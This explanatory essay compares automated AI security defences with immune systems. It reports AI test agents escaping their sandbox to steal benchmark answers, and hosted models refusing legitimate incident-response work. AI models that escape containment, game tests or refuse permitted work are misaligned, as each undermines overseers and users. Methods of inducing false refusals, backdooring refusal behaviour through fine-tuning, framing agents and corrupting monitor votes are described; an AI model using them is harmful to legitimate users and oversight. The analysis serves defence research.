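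A hunter/killer AI would look like an attack to almost everyone else's defences. Vermeer notes that it would need advanced hacking abilities to get into computers and stay there. A company's defensive AI would detect an unknown program breaking in, copying itself and interfering with other programs, and would correctly classify it as an intruder. When the defensive AI tried to remove the hunter, the hunter might treat this as resistance from the rogue AI and attack harder.

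The same misunderstanding could occur between countries. Vermeer warns that an unannounced nuclear pulse would look exactly like a first strike and invite retaliation. He also expects that if the US withdrew the routes that direct internet traffic, automated monitors would detect the anomaly and probably reverse or filter the changes. The monitors would be working correctly but undoing another defence's work. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acting as senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind it. Automated defences would have to identify the attacker much faster, or act before anyone knew who it was.

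How far such an exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose one defence responds to every hostile act with an action *a* times as severe, and the other with one *b* times as severe. Each full exchange multiplies the severity by *ab*. If both multipliers are 0.8, a mistaken action with a severity of 1 leads to total harm of 5, and the exchange dies out. If both are 1.2, the fiftieth reply is about 9,000 times as severe as the original mistake. Two automated defences that each reply within a second would reach that point in less than a minute, even with no attacker.

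Something similar happened between two pricing programs in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, but together they raised the prices by about 27% each round, and the higher one passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

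The formula also means that an operator can stop runaway escalation by making its defence respond less severely than the action that provoked it. If one defence multiplies severity by 1.2 and the other by 0.8, ab is 0.96, and the exchange slowly dies out. The exchange will still escalate if the other side's multiplier is large enough to push ab above 1.

Limiting where a defence may act provides a firmer guarantee. If two companies' defences can act only inside their own networks, the worst they can do to each other is cut every connection between them. That could be very expensive for both companies, but the damage is limited, and their staff can restore the connections after a phone call. There is no such limit when defences may enter other people's computers. Governments that want to keep a hunter/killer AI in reserve would therefore need to agree in advance on how other countries' defences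 could recognise it and who could order it to stop.

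## How attackers can turn a defence against its own side

Two automated defences can fight each other by accident. An attacker can also cause such mistakes deliberately by working out what a defence reacts to and making something harmless look like it. Some infections similarly cause the immune system to attack the body, though probably without any benefit to the microbe. Security researchers have used this method against programs that filter out computer worms and against the safeguards on language models.

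### Molecular mimicry and rheumatic fever

Some microbes carry molecules that resemble the body's own, a resemblance immunologists call molecular mimicry. T cells and antibodies that respond to the microbe may also bind the body's version and attack healthy tissue. Christen and Hintermann (2026) explain in *Molecular mimicry revisited* that the term originally described a disguise. A parasite that resembles its host is harder to recognise, so natural selection can favour the resemblance, and the autoimmune attack is a side effect.

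Such resemblances are common. In one experiment that Christen and Hintermann cite, researchers tested more than 600 antibodies against 11 viruses and found that 3.5% also bound to tissue from uninfected mice. But binding to tissue on a microscope slide doesn't show that an antibody would cause disease.

A partial resemblance seems to be more dangerous than an exact copy, because the thymus has already removed many of the T cells that would react to an exact copy. In another experiment, researchers infected mice with a virus carrying a human liver protein. The mice's T cells reacted most strongly to stretches of the protein that shared 50–70% of their sequence with the mouse version.

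Rheumatic fever is the classic human example. According to *Unveiling the Group A Streptococcus Vaccine-Based L-Rhamnose*, it usually begins two to three weeks after a sore throat caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*, and it inflames the heart in 50–78% of patients, often leaving a leaky valve. The bacterium's surface carries M protein, which is coiled like myosin, a protein in heart muscle. *A mini review of the pathogenesis of acute rheumatic fever* notes that the similar regions of the two proteins share 40% or less of their sequence, so antibodies probably respond to their common shape.

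Christen and Hintermann set four conditions for proving that mimicry drives a disease. The microbe and the body must have similar molecules, some antibodies or T cells must recognise both, the infection must be linked to the disease in human populations, and researchers must be able to reproduce the disease in animals. They judge that rheumatic fever meets all four. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* disagrees about the fourth because it considers the animal models inadequate. It also says researchers lack experimental proof that the bacterium's M protein is responsible. The infection clearly triggers the disease, but researchers are less sure which of the bacterium's molecules does so.

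### Epstein-Barr virus and multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Researchers have long suspected that the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, plays a part. The link was hard to prove because about 94% of healthy adults also carry the virus.

Bjornevik, Cortese and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis*, studied more than 10 million young adults in the US military, of whom 955 developed multiple sclerosis. Infection with Epstein-Barr virus raised the risk 32-fold, while infection with cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way, did not raise it.

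The military had kept blood samples, so the researchers could check whether infection or MS came first. *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?* (Hrastelj and Robertson, 2022) reports that all but one of the 801 patients with enough stored blood had caught the virus before their symptoms began. A blood marker of nerve damage also rose only after infection, so early, unnoticed MS is unlikely to have made these people more prone to catching the virus.

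The figure of 32 is imprecise because it depends on a comparison group in which only one person developed MS. A stronger objection, from Horwitz, Hayes-Conroy and colleagues (2022) in *Falling down the biological rabbit hole*, is that the association was strong only for people who caught the virus during their service. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold risk that Hrastelj and Robertson report for people who already had the virus when the study began.

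The military study is strong evidence that the virus helps cause MS, but it can't show how. Lanz, Brewer and colleagues (2022), in *Clonally expanded B cells in multiple sclerosis bind EBV EBNA1 and GlialCAM*, proposed mimicry as a mechanism. They found antibodies in patients' spinal fluid that bind both a viral protein, EBNA1, and a brain protein, GlialCAM. When they immunised mice with part of EBNA1 and then induced a disease similar to MS, the mice became sicker than controls. But according to *The EBV-MS connection*, only 20–25% of patients have this cross-reaction, and some healthy people have antibodies to both proteins.

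EBNA1 resembles a second brain protein, ANO2. Researchers had already found antibodies that bind both proteins, and in 2026 they reported T cells that recognise both. Meinl and Münz (2026), in *Triggering multiple sclerosis*, report that 57% of patients had T cells that recognise ANO2, compared with about 15% of people without MS. They also estimate that about 1 in 1,000 infected people develops MS. At those rates, 100,000 infected people would include roughly 57 with both MS and these T cells, and about 15,000 with the T cells but no MS. Klotz, Wattjes and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Multiple sclerosis*, report that in mice the T cells worsened an existing brain disease but could not cause one alone.

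Epstein-Barr virus may also contribute to multiple sclerosis (MS) without mimicry. A B cell that picks up myelin in the brain normally dies unless a T cell gives it a second signal. The virus makes a protein, LMP1, that imitates this signal and is always switched on. In mice, self-reactive B cells with LMP1 survived and damaged myelin. Meinl and Münz suspect that several such events have to coincide in one person, which would explain why MS is rare even though the virus is common.

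### Allergy attacks on worm filters

Worms such as Blaster spread too fast for people to write filters by hand, so researchers built programs that write them automatically. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) warned that an attacker could make such a program block normal traffic.

These programs first pick out suspicious messages, typically because the traffic departs from its usual pattern. They then look for a string of characters that those messages share, and block every later message containing it. *Paper 4* (2007), a blog summary of the attack, explains that many programs use different methods for the two steps. An attacker can therefore send messages that behave like a worm but contain a string from ordinary traffic. If every order placed at an online shop contains that string, the new filter will block all orders, even after the attacker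 stops.

The obvious remedy is to test each new filter on a store of normal traffic and discard any filter that matches it, as the thymus does with T cells. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this doesn't solve the problem as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they designed two attacks that this test cannot stop.

The check could miss harm to normal traffic that isn't in the store. Traffic changes, so a store collected last week contains no requests for a product that goes on sale tomorrow. A store can also lack rare requests. If 1 in 50,000 requests to a hospital's website is for its page on treating poisoning, a store of 10,000 requests has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. An attacker could then get that page blocked without the check detecting it.

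Tolerating a small share of errors is also riskier when an attacker can choose the errors. The Thymus Simulator that Shen and colleagues propose for AI agents would accept a defence that blocks up to 1–5% of benign actions. If the blocked actions were random, many would be unimportant, but an attacker who can provoke the system into making new defences could try to make them block the most important 1%, such as the final step in paying suppliers. To measure similar damage to websites, Chung and Mok used a metric based on PageRank, Google's method for estimating how likely someone following links at random is to reach each page. By such a measure, blocking a shop's front page does far more damage than blocking the page for one obscure product.

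### Making AI safeguards refuse harmless requests

Most research on attacking AI safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past them. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) instead tried to make a safeguard reject harmless requests. They added a short piece of text to the requests and measured how often the safeguard rejected them. A program found the text by starting with something openly harmful, then repeatedly changing and shortening it while checking that it still caused rejections. The final text was often only 30 or 40 characters long and looked like nonsense.

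To use this against someone, an attacker has to get the text into that person's requests, for example by tampering with a template that the person's software adds to every message. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguards rejected when the text was at the end of the request.

| Safeguard | Attacker can inspect the model | Attacker can only send it queries |
|---|---|---|
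| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 15.5% |

The attack worked more often on newer versions of Llama Guard, a free model from Meta that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Averaged over seven variants in which the attacker could inspect the model, it succeeded about 76% of the time on the first version, 90% on the second and 93% on the third. Meta may have made the newer versions more sensitive to harmful text without testing whether someone could exploit that sensitivity.

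Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons step by step, but this is doubtful, since GPT-4o answers without the long reasoning of later models. The comparison is also uneven, because Llama Guard only flags text, while GPT-4o is a general model that has to refuse the request itself. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

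The researchers tested two existing jailbreak defences against the attacks that used knowledge of the model. One makes random changes to the input, and the other adds text designed to counteract the attacker's. At least 40% of the attacks still worked. Both defences also made the safeguards much worse even when nobody was attacking. The safeguards caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of ordinary ones.

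An attacker can also tamper with the examples used to fine-tune a model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few harmless requests paired with refusals, and it then refused 57% of other harmless requests. When they instead used 20 examples that taught it to refuse only if a particular ordinary sentence was present, it refused 78% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o refused 2% and 13%, respectively.

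These experiments did not involve agents reading web pages or emails, where an outsider could plant text without tampering with anyone's software. The closest test put the attack text at a random place in the request. Llama Guard 3 then rejected 84% of requests if the attacker could inspect the model and 51% if not. The attack was less effective on long requests, and agents often read far more than 3,000 characters, the length of the longest requests tested. But a safeguard that checks each email separately would still process short texts.

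Even an attack with a low success rate could disable an agent. Suppose planted text makes a safeguard reject 12% of an agent's requests, the lowest rate for GPT-4o in the query-only tests, and the company suspends any account after three rejections. If the rejections are independent, the agent has about a 95% chance of losing its account within 50 requests.

### Framing a legitimate agent

A rogue agent could frame a legitimate one by sending it a document that the legitimate agent's safeguard will mistake for an attack in progress. This scenario is conjecture, extrapolated from Zhang and colleagues' results. If the legitimate agent obeys instructions in the document, the attacker controls it and the defence is right to stop it. If it only reads the document, it has done nothing wrong, but a defence that looks only at the text may not be able to tell the difference.

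Framing can make a defence do more harm than it prevents. In the hypothetical company with 10 rogue sessions in a million, the total harm without a defence is 100,000F, where F is the harm from an average wrongful stop. A good detector reduces this to about 2,000F. But if each rogue agent frames 100 legitimate agents before the defence catches it, and chooses ones whose interruption does 100 times the usual harm, those 1,000 wrongful stops add 100,000F. The total is then about 102,000F, slightly more than with no defence.

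A rogue agent may also benefit from false alarms that affect nothing important. If there are many of them, staff might raise the alarm threshold or switch the defence off, which would let real attacks through.

The defence could quarantine the suspicious document instead of the agent that received it, and stop the agent only if it takes a suspicious action. Credentials tied to a secret key would make it harder for the rogue agent to take such an action in the other agent's name.

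### Forged warnings between defenders

Defences that share warnings can react faster, but an attacker may forge the warnings. Parasites do something similar. Schrom and colleagues report that they often imitate or soak up cytokines, which makes the immune system respond ineffectively. Individual T cells vary widely in how much cytokine they release, and the response depends on the total from many cells, so interfering with one signal usually changes little. The body also combines several kinds of signal, which are harder to forge together.

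A group of AI monitors that vote could gain some of the same protection, depending on how many votes it takes to stop a session. Suppose ten independent monitors each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate sessions, and any three flags stop a session. An attacker who controls some of the monitors can choose a legitimate session and make all of those monitors flag it.

| Monitors the attacker controls | Chance of stopping the chosen session |
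|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 100% |

Requiring five flags would cut the chance with two corrupted monitors to about 0.005%. If each honest monitor catches 80% of rogue sessions, the group would still catch 94%, even if the two corrupted monitors never flagged one. But if all ten monitors run on the same model, an attacker who finds text that triggers one can probably trigger the rest without controlling any of them.

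The idea that attackers could forge warnings between AI defenders is also conjecture, although forged messages are an old problem on computer networks. Digital signatures can show which defender sent a warning, but an attacker who has taken over a defender can use it to sign false ones. A company that receives a warning about one of its agents could watch the agent more closely or slow it down, and suspend it only if the company's own records support the warning.

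### Attacks through an innocent party's machine

Human attackers have long worked through other people's computers. Schrom and colleagues mention owners whose machines are used, without their knowledge, in denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. They compare such third parties to the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A rogue AI agent could do the same using existing techniques, although the idea that it would do so to provoke a defence is conjecture.

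The attacker can choose which innocent party the defence acts against, to suit its purpose. Suppose it takes over a server at the company that processes a shop's payments and attacks the shop from there. The shop's defence correctly detects the attack and blocks the server, so the shop can no longer take payments. If the defence was also allowed to strike back, it could disable payments for every other shop that uses the same processor. A narrower response would block only the hostile traffic, leave the payment connection open, and alert the processor's staff, who can remove the intruder from their server.

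## What current AI defences do to legitimate users and agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help study the attack, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The safeguards reacted to genuine records of the attack, not to a trick, and couldn't identify the people submitting those records as its victims.

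### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' own safeguards for the test and left them only one connection to the internet, a proxy for downloading software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, escaped through it, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They took three partial sets of answers to a different test.

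Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes the company's response to an intrusion. A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the attack. Staff tried to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events, using leading models through their commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data left the company's network.

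The disclosure did not name the models that refused. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company's later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Neither the disclosure nor the article gives the number of refused requests or the time lost, so an error rate can't be calculated from them.

The responders were authorised users, so the refusals were autoimmune errors. Only the defenders had to work around refusals, because the attacking agents ran without safeguards.

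The refusals hampered the analysis of the attack but not its containment. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun containment when the two companies connected. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The request came a week after the attack ended, so it doesn't show how fast Hugging Face acted.

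Analysing the log was also part of containment, because Hugging Face used it to work out which credentials the attackers had touched. A company without a second model might have had to replace every credential, or leave a stolen one working while staff read the log themselves.

### Access for verified defenders

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders can't have their accounts flagged or their tools refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Delangue's business is built around the open models he recommends as the solution. Hugging Face is more cautious in its disclosure, where it says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

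Defenders already had another option in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 14 April, three months before the attack, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a model for members that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Members still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the programme aims to prevent data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face joined after the attack as part of settling its dispute with OpenAI.

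Programmes like this are a good remedy in principle, because safeguards can then depend on who is asking as well as what the text looks like. But the models that refused were Anthropic's, so joining OpenAI's programme earlier would not have changed those refusals. It would have given Hugging Face another model to try, though that model might also have refused to process thousands of real attack commands. A company has to enrol before it needs help, and small companies without security staff are probably the least likely to do so. A thief who takes over a verified account also gets the more permissive model.

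AI companies have reasons to keep their safeguards strict. In June, Forlini reports, the Trump administration invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after it heard that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, complained that safeguards had "impaired defensive security" at Hugging Face. A company that misses a threat can be stopped from distributing its model, while one that wrongly refuses a request usually faces only a complaint and perhaps the loss of a customer. That difference probably leads companies to refuse requests more readily than their users would choose.

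### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Hugging Face's log looked like an attack because it recorded one. Prompt injection detectors can also mistake harmless text for an attack merely because it shares some words with attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test of this called NotInject. They looked for words that are much more common in injection attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked them. A typical harmless use would be to ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning in a program.

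The table compares the share of these sentences that each detector blocked with the share of real attacks it caught in two other collections.

| Detector | Harmless sentences blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a detector | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
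| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard let through only 3 of the 339 harmless sentences, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell attacks from ordinary text. Llama Guard 3 blocked only one harmless sentence, but it missed most attacks. ProtectAI v2 blocked more harmless sentences than InjecGuard and also missed more attacks, which shows that some false alarms come from poor design and add no protection.

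To reduce false alarms in their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens and retrained the detector on them. The share of harmless test sentences it blocked fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. This method has the same aim as negative selection, but it retrains a faulty detector instead of discarding it.

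This result may overstate how much better the detector became at judging harmless text in general. The same language model wrote the 1,000 training sentences and the 339 test sentences, and it built both around one, two or three suspicious words, so the detector may mainly have learned to recognise that kind of sentence.

Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. Each group contains only 113 sentences, so 10.6% is 12 mistakes. NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers could have trained their models on similar sentences.

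### Prompts from other sources

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether such training works on text from other sources. They evaluated seven detectors, three of which they trained themselves. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on attacks and harmless text like those in its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1. The same detector blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects taken from public collections.

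They then added harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data, much as Li and Liu had done. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had designed in the same style, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. The result casts doubt on whether NotInject scores show how a detector treats real users, at least for detectors trained on similar sentences.

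Shire and Kim also tried the whole range of thresholds for their three detectors and repeated the training of two of them five times. No setting met their target of an F1 score of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless public prompts. Even at its most favourable threshold, each type of detector blocked between about 23% and 28% of these prompts on average.

These figures overstate the harm to an average user, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause false alarms. They are more relevant to people who work in security, like Hugging Face's responders, who send many such prompts and so face the harm repeatedly.

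### Ordinary work by agents

An AI agent mostly reads the output of its tools, such as search results, account records and confirmation messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often 15 detectors would stop an agent because of harmless tool output. The data came from two sets of practice tasks for agents, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and workplace chat) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline).

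Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls. Liu ran these calls without any AI model or attacker, so every output was certain to be harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. A task counted as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs.

The first three columns of figures in the table use each detector's normal threshold. For the last column, Liu adjusted each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, then measured how many injected outputs it caught.

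| Detector | AgentDojo outputs wrongly flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 23.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 69.4% |
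| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 82.2% |

Liu found that PIGuard and InjecGuard gave identical scores on every input, so they are effectively the same detector. That detector blocked about one in eight NotInject sentences and would stop more than half of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. One output it flagged was a message confirming that a password had been updated, which contains no instruction.

A detector's false-alarm rate on other text doesn't predict its false-alarm rate on agent tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete examples from another injection test, BIPIA, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Horizon-Labs, which had the best results on both sets of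 agent tasks, was trained on inputs like the ones agents see, and its training data didn't overlap with any of the tests.

The best detectors in the table raise few false alarms and also catch the most attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard improved on both measures between versions. The first version would have stopped 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 9.5% of the attacks. A stronger defence can therefore avoid harming more legitimate agents, though changing the threshold on a given detector still reduces one type of error by increasing the other.

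Even defences with good test results could stop many legitimate tasks. A defence that stopped none of 97 tasks could still have a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%. If Horizon-Labs stopped 1.6% of the hypothetical company's million sessions, the same share as on τ-bench, it would stop about 16,000 legitimate sessions. The AgentDojo tasks are also short, with an average of 3.5 tool outputs each. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of outputs would stop about 45% of 100-output tasks if its errors were independent, and fewer if they clustered.

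Operators can reduce these losses by treating some alarms as provisional. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested a combination of defences that wrongly filtered or scrutinised 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents. Most of the mistakes involved text that looks like instructions, such as technical manuals. One part of the system examined what the model did after reading a document, which helped the system recover from overly aggressive filtering. This check acts as a second signal because a manual may contain commands that the agent never carries out.

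Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who studied a particular detector would get past it more often than these attacks did. The false-alarm measurements don't have that weakness, but they are based on the assumption that a flagged output always prevents the user from completing the task.

### Defenders in a simulated network

The detectors above only judge text, while CAGE Challenge 4, a competition whose simulator researchers still use, tests programs that act across a network. Five defending programs work as a team to protect a simulated organisation's computers from a scripted attacker while simulated employees try to work. The programs can analyse a machine, set up decoys, block traffic, remove malicious processes, or restore a machine to a clean state, which takes it out of service for a while. The team starts at zero and loses points when employees can't work or reach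 services, whoever caused the problem, and when the attacker damages a system.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined the two main defenders with publicly available code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to improve its score. The researchers ran each defender for 100 episodes of 500 steps.

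KEEP restored about 77 machines per episode, but the attacker was present on only 45.6% of them, so it took about 42 clean machines out of service per episode. This was still much better than choosing at random, since the attacker was present on an average of 18.9% of the machines that KEEP could restore. When KEEP removed processes, the attacker was present in 24.1% of cases, which was hardly better than choosing at random.

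H-MARL Expert made fewer mistakes than KEEP. Its restorations and removals were correct 75.4% of the time, according to its developers' own program, which counts the two together. The comparable figure for KEEP is 33.3%, and H-MARL's rules for a correct removal are stricter. H-MARL also lost fewer points, about 131 per episode compared with KEEP's 191. As with the injection detectors, the defender that harmed fewer innocent targets also did better overall.

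The lost points don't measure harm to employees. The simulator deducts one point for every restoration to represent the machine's time out of service, whether the machine is a busy file server or an idle laptop. This penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses, although the competition's published scoring tables don't list it.

If a defending program orders a restoration while it is still carrying out an earlier action, the simulator ignores the order but still deducts the point. KEEP normally avoids this by checking whether it is busy. When the researchers turned that check off, KEEP lost about 100 more points per episode, almost all of them for ignored orders that took no machine out of service. The simulator's function for breaking down losses by machine doesn't work, so researchers can't tell from a team's score how much of the damage came from the team's own attacks on clean machines, how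 much from its correct responses, and how much from the attacker.

### Correct responses that cost too much

Rice and colleagues also gave KEEP a supervisor that could see which machines the attacker controlled. Whenever a defending program was free and had such a machine in its area, the supervisor ordered a restoration; otherwise, KEEP acted as usual. The share of restorations that hit a machine the attacker was using rose from 45.6% to 65.2%.

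The supervised team's much better aim did not measurably improve its score. Per episode, it lost 36.9 more points to restoration penalties, because it restored more machines, and 31.4 fewer points to everything else. The net loss of 5.5 points is small enough to be due to chance. Knowing exactly where the attacker is doesn't help much if removing it loses about as many points as leaving it alone.

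KEEP's losses rose from about 187 to 1,116 points when it faced a second attacker, written to move faster and concentrate on disrupting services. A supervisor that waited at least 32 steps between its orders to the same program gained only 12.5 points against the ordinary attacker, but recovered 67.3% of the extra losses that the more dangerous one caused. The value of being ready to take machines offline can therefore vary greatly with the attacker, and a defence tuned on mild attacks may take them offline too rarely during severe ones.

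### Language models as network defenders

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models in charge of the simulated network. A team run entirely by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, lost an average of 2,547 points across several attackers, while a version of KEEP that the researchers trained themselves lost 493. Against an attacker that focused on damaging important services, the GPT-4o-mini team did worse than no defenders at all.

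The researchers looked more closely at another model, o3-mini, and found that it mostly set up decoys and analysed machines. It avoided restoring them, possibly because its instructions warned that restoring machines could disrupt users. If GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly, many of its losses came from attacks it failed to stop, so the result may not mean that the defence did more harm than the threat.

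Some of the models' errors could still harm legitimate users. The models sometimes misread which defender had sent a warning, which could lead them to act in the wrong part of the network. Before the researchers defined the "Remove" action, a model assumed that it disconnected a machine, but it only erases malicious processes. A human administrator could make the same mistake, but would probably notice when users started calling.

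Each experiment lasted only two episodes, so the averages are rough. Current models might do far better or make different mistakes. Castro and colleagues point out that real attackers often steal data without disrupting anything. The simulator's score mostly measures disruption, so it can make a defender that ignores quiet data theft look sensible.

### Rogue agents in open networks

None of these measurements covers an autonomous defence that pursues rogue agents across networks with many owners. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies do automatically isolate or reinstall machines that show a known sign of attack, but the evidence about learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. In the CAGE simulator, one organisation owns everything the defenders may act on, and the researchers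 can look up which machines the attacker controls.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into four accounts on four outside services, as Forlini reports. They launched the main attack from an unsecured program that belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A defence that tried to stop the agents at their source would have had to act on that customer's program, so it could have shut down an innocent company's work even if it had identified the agents correctly.

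It would also have needed a way to distinguish the rogue agents from legitimate ones on the same services. Drawing on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Help Net Security lists the behaviour that convinced investigators that an AI was responsible. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, ran huge numbers of operations in parallel, and mixed brilliant moves with pointless commands. This behaviour is evidence that an AI is at work but not that it is rogue, because a legitimate coding agent can behave the same way when it performs poorly.

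Operators could start measuring mistaken identifications without risking anyone's work. They could run a defence that only records which agents it would have stopped, then ask the agents' owners whether they had authorised the activity. This would count errors only among the owners who replied, and it would not measure collateral damage, because nothing would go offline.

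## Where the comparison with the immune system fails

Nobody has measured how often an autonomous defence would attack legitimate agents on open networks, so predictions depend partly on how closely such a defence would resemble an immune system. The researchers who proposed the comparison acknowledged its limits early on. Some differences between AI defences and immune systems would make autoimmune errors more likely in AI, while others would make them rarer or easier to undo.

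### The limits its authors stated

Somayaji and colleagues wrote in 1997 that computer security has five aims: confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness. The immune system really has only one, survival, which is mostly a mixture of integrity and availability. It does not protect secrets, and they called this "probably the most important limitation of the analogy".

The need to keep data secret makes autoimmune errors more likely. Many people carry cytomegalovirus for life with little harm, so the body can leave it alone while it is dormant. A company can't ignore an agent that quietly copies customer records, so its defence has to act on weaker evidence. A defensive AI can also breach that secrecy itself. A T cell does no harm by examining a healthy cell, but an AI that reads every employee's messages invades their privacy even if it never blocks anyone.

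Schrom and colleagues think the goals of the two kinds of defence are more alike than they seem. An immune system has to save energy, help heal wounds and let other organs work, all of which serve reproduction. Security software has to be cheap and fast and leave legitimate programs alone, which helps it attract users and stay in use. They explain these constraints well but don't address confidentiality.

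Somayaji and colleagues warned that engineers who imitate biology might overlook better solutions or inherit assumptions that don't suit computers. They expected computers to handle most security problems automatically as networks got faster, but did not necessarily want them to be as independent as an immune system. Decades later, Somayaji called the 1994 paper on negative selection foundational partly because it "shows how much work remains" between computer science and immunology.

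### Garrett's test of usefulness

In *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?*, Garrett (2005) counted a method as useful only if it was both distinctive and effective. A distinctive method has symbols, expressions or processes that nobody can convert into those of an existing method. An effective one produces unique, better or faster results on a task of practical interest. Garrett gave no credit for biological inspiration, because different sources of inspiration can lead to mathematically identical methods.

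He applied this test to three kinds of artificial immune system: negative selection; clonal selection, which copies how B cells that match a microbe multiply and mutate; and immune networks, in which artificial antibodies stimulate and suppress one another. He considered all three distinctive but found less evidence that they were effective. For example, only one researcher seemed to have compared negative selection with other methods. Methods based on the danger model were too new to judge.

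Garrett concluded that artificial immune systems were "almost" useful. Their biggest problem was that they were the undisputed best method for very few tasks. Even "almost" was generous, because a method could count as effective by passing only one of three tests. He expected the field to become more useful within a few years, but the security successes that Schrom and colleagues list all date from 2000 or earlier.

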